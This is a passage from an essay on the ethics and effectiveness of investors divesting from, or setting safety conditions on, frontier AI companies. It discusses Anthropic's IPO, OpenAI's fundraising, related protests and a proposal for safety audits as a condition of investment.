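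But $4.8 billion is only about half a percent of what the company has committed to spend, and there were plenty of other buyers. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price of $83 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anyone who refused to buy at $83 on moral grounds was easy to replace, as Berk and van Binsbergen would have predicted.

Some of the largest investors are also unlikely to refuse to invest. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing, so they will get part of their money back as revenue. Lenders are also involved. The newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that banks and investment firms have organised a $63 billion company to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.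 As with coal, a bank that refused to take part might be harder to replace than a shareholder.

OpenAI has put off its IPO until 2027. At the end of October, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the target for its current private fundraising from $30 billion to about $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The newsletter links OpenAI's difficulty raising funds to investors saving their money for Anthropic. The smaller target shows that reluctant investors can reduce what an AI company raises, though in this case their reasons seem to have been financial.

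The profit part of the fifth premise is weaker for AI. An oil company's shareholders make money when customers burn the oil, which is what causes the harm, but an AI company's shareholders make money only as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen. They are like the owners of an airline that skips repairs. The airline's profits come from flights that land safely, but its owners still gain from the danger because they keep the money saved on repairs. So the AI investor's fault would be profiting from a risk that other people have to bear, and an investor in a company that took adequate precautions would not have this fault.

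This also changes the financial argument. For fossil fuels, the financial and moral arguments depend on opposite outcomes, but an AI catastrophe would be a moral disaster that also wiped out everyone's savings, including those of investors who had sold. Kemp and colleagues note that no choice of shares can protect an investor from a danger to the whole planet. An investor who fears losing money in an AI catastrophe therefore has a reason to make the companies safer, but selling would give no protection.

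### Has anyone asked investors to stay away?

No organised divestment campaign appears to be motivated mainly by the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest is Stop Funding Billionaires, an American campaign to keep retirement savings and public money away from very rich people and their companies. Its petition, Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, asks banks, institutional investors and managers of public funds to boycott Anthropic's IPO and pause all investment in AI and data centres. It complains that Anthropic was going public even though its own chief executive wanted to slow AI down for safety reasons.

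Safety is one of the campaign's reasons, but not the main one. Stop Funding Billionaires describes its opponents as the ultrawealthy and lists threats to democracy, workers and immigrants. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that speakers at the protest in New York on the day of the IPO talked mostly about pensions, jobs, surveillance and the environment. James Inniss, one of the organisers, said Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He expected the AI boom to collapse and people to lose their retirement savings as a result.

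Another protester, Bryce Rogers, did object to the danger. He complained that the IPO was going ahead while the public knew too little about the risks, even after METR, which evaluates AI models, had published a report on Anthropic. On the same day, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco over human control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026). Neither protest amounts to a campaign for particular institutions to divest.

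Other groups have looked at who funds AI, but for different reasons. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that at least 182 pension funds have invested in companies whose AI has current or possible military uses. The Consumer Federation of America's *Is Your Pension Plan Funding Elon Musk?* (2026) is a guide for savers who don't want their pensions to fund his AI projects.

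No investor seems to have publicly refused to invest in Anthropic or OpenAI because of the risk of catastrophe. The doubts reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) came from analysts who thought investors had become more sceptical about high valuations. The absence of such refusals is little evidence about whether the argument is sound, since the oil industry faced no divestment campaign before 2010 either.

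Avoiding AI companies would also be difficult for many institutions. Alphabet and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the IPO price, and both are in most funds that track the US stock market. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would automatically buy its shares. A pension fund that wanted to avoid frontier AI would have to exclude some of the largest companies in the world, which would change its returns much more than excluding coal.

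### Selling or setting conditions

Alex Friedman, co-founder of the investment data company Novata, proposes that large investors attach conditions to their money instead. In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, he argues that governments are too divided to agree on rules for AI and that companies can't restrain themselves while they compete. Sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments together control more than $75 trillion. Because they own part of nearly everything, a catastrophe anywhere would hurt them.

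His plan has three parts:

1. A founding group of funds agrees on what to measure, and requires every asset manager that handles its money to report it.
2. An independent non-profit body combines the reports and publishes benchmarks, so that each fund can compare its exposure with that of others.
3. Companies in high-risk fields have to pass independent safety audits before they can get the funds' money.

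The plan suits the charge about safeguards, because a company could meet the conditions and keep building these systems. It does little to address the view that no company should build them at all. The plan would also reduce the problem of replacement among investors, since other buyers are harder to find when many of the world's largest funds refuse together.

The weakest part of Friedman's case is his claim that the danger is "specific, quantifiable". No one can yet measure the chance that a company will cause a catastrophe. The funds could measure other things, such as whether outside auditors had tested a model and how quickly the company fixed the problems they found, but a company could do well on all of these and still be dangerous.

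Friedman's main historical example is also less encouraging than he suggests. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, an American minister, drew up standards for US companies operating in South Africa, and large investors adopted them. Ten years later, as Friedman acknowledges, Sullivan gave up on the standards and called for companies to leave. Investors who set conditions should therefore decide in advance what would make them give up. If OpenAI meets its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, investors may not have the five to ten years that Kemp and colleagues usually allow.

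Buying shares to vote would do little at Anthropic. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. This protects Amodei's promise from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also means shareholders can't make him keep it. Kemp and colleagues point out that a founder-run company can change quickly if someone persuades the founders, and that companies which depend on scarce, highly skilled staff are sensitive to their views. Google let its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme, lapse after employees objected. The 1,200 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may therefore have more influence over their employers than most shareholders do.

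Investors have the best chance to set conditions before they invest, and at Anthropic much of that chance has gone. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more. The Tech Portal puts its commitments due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, so Anthropic could pay them three times over without raising more. OpenAI is still raising money privately and has yet to hold its IPO, so funds that want outside safety audits as a condition of investing have more bargaining power there.
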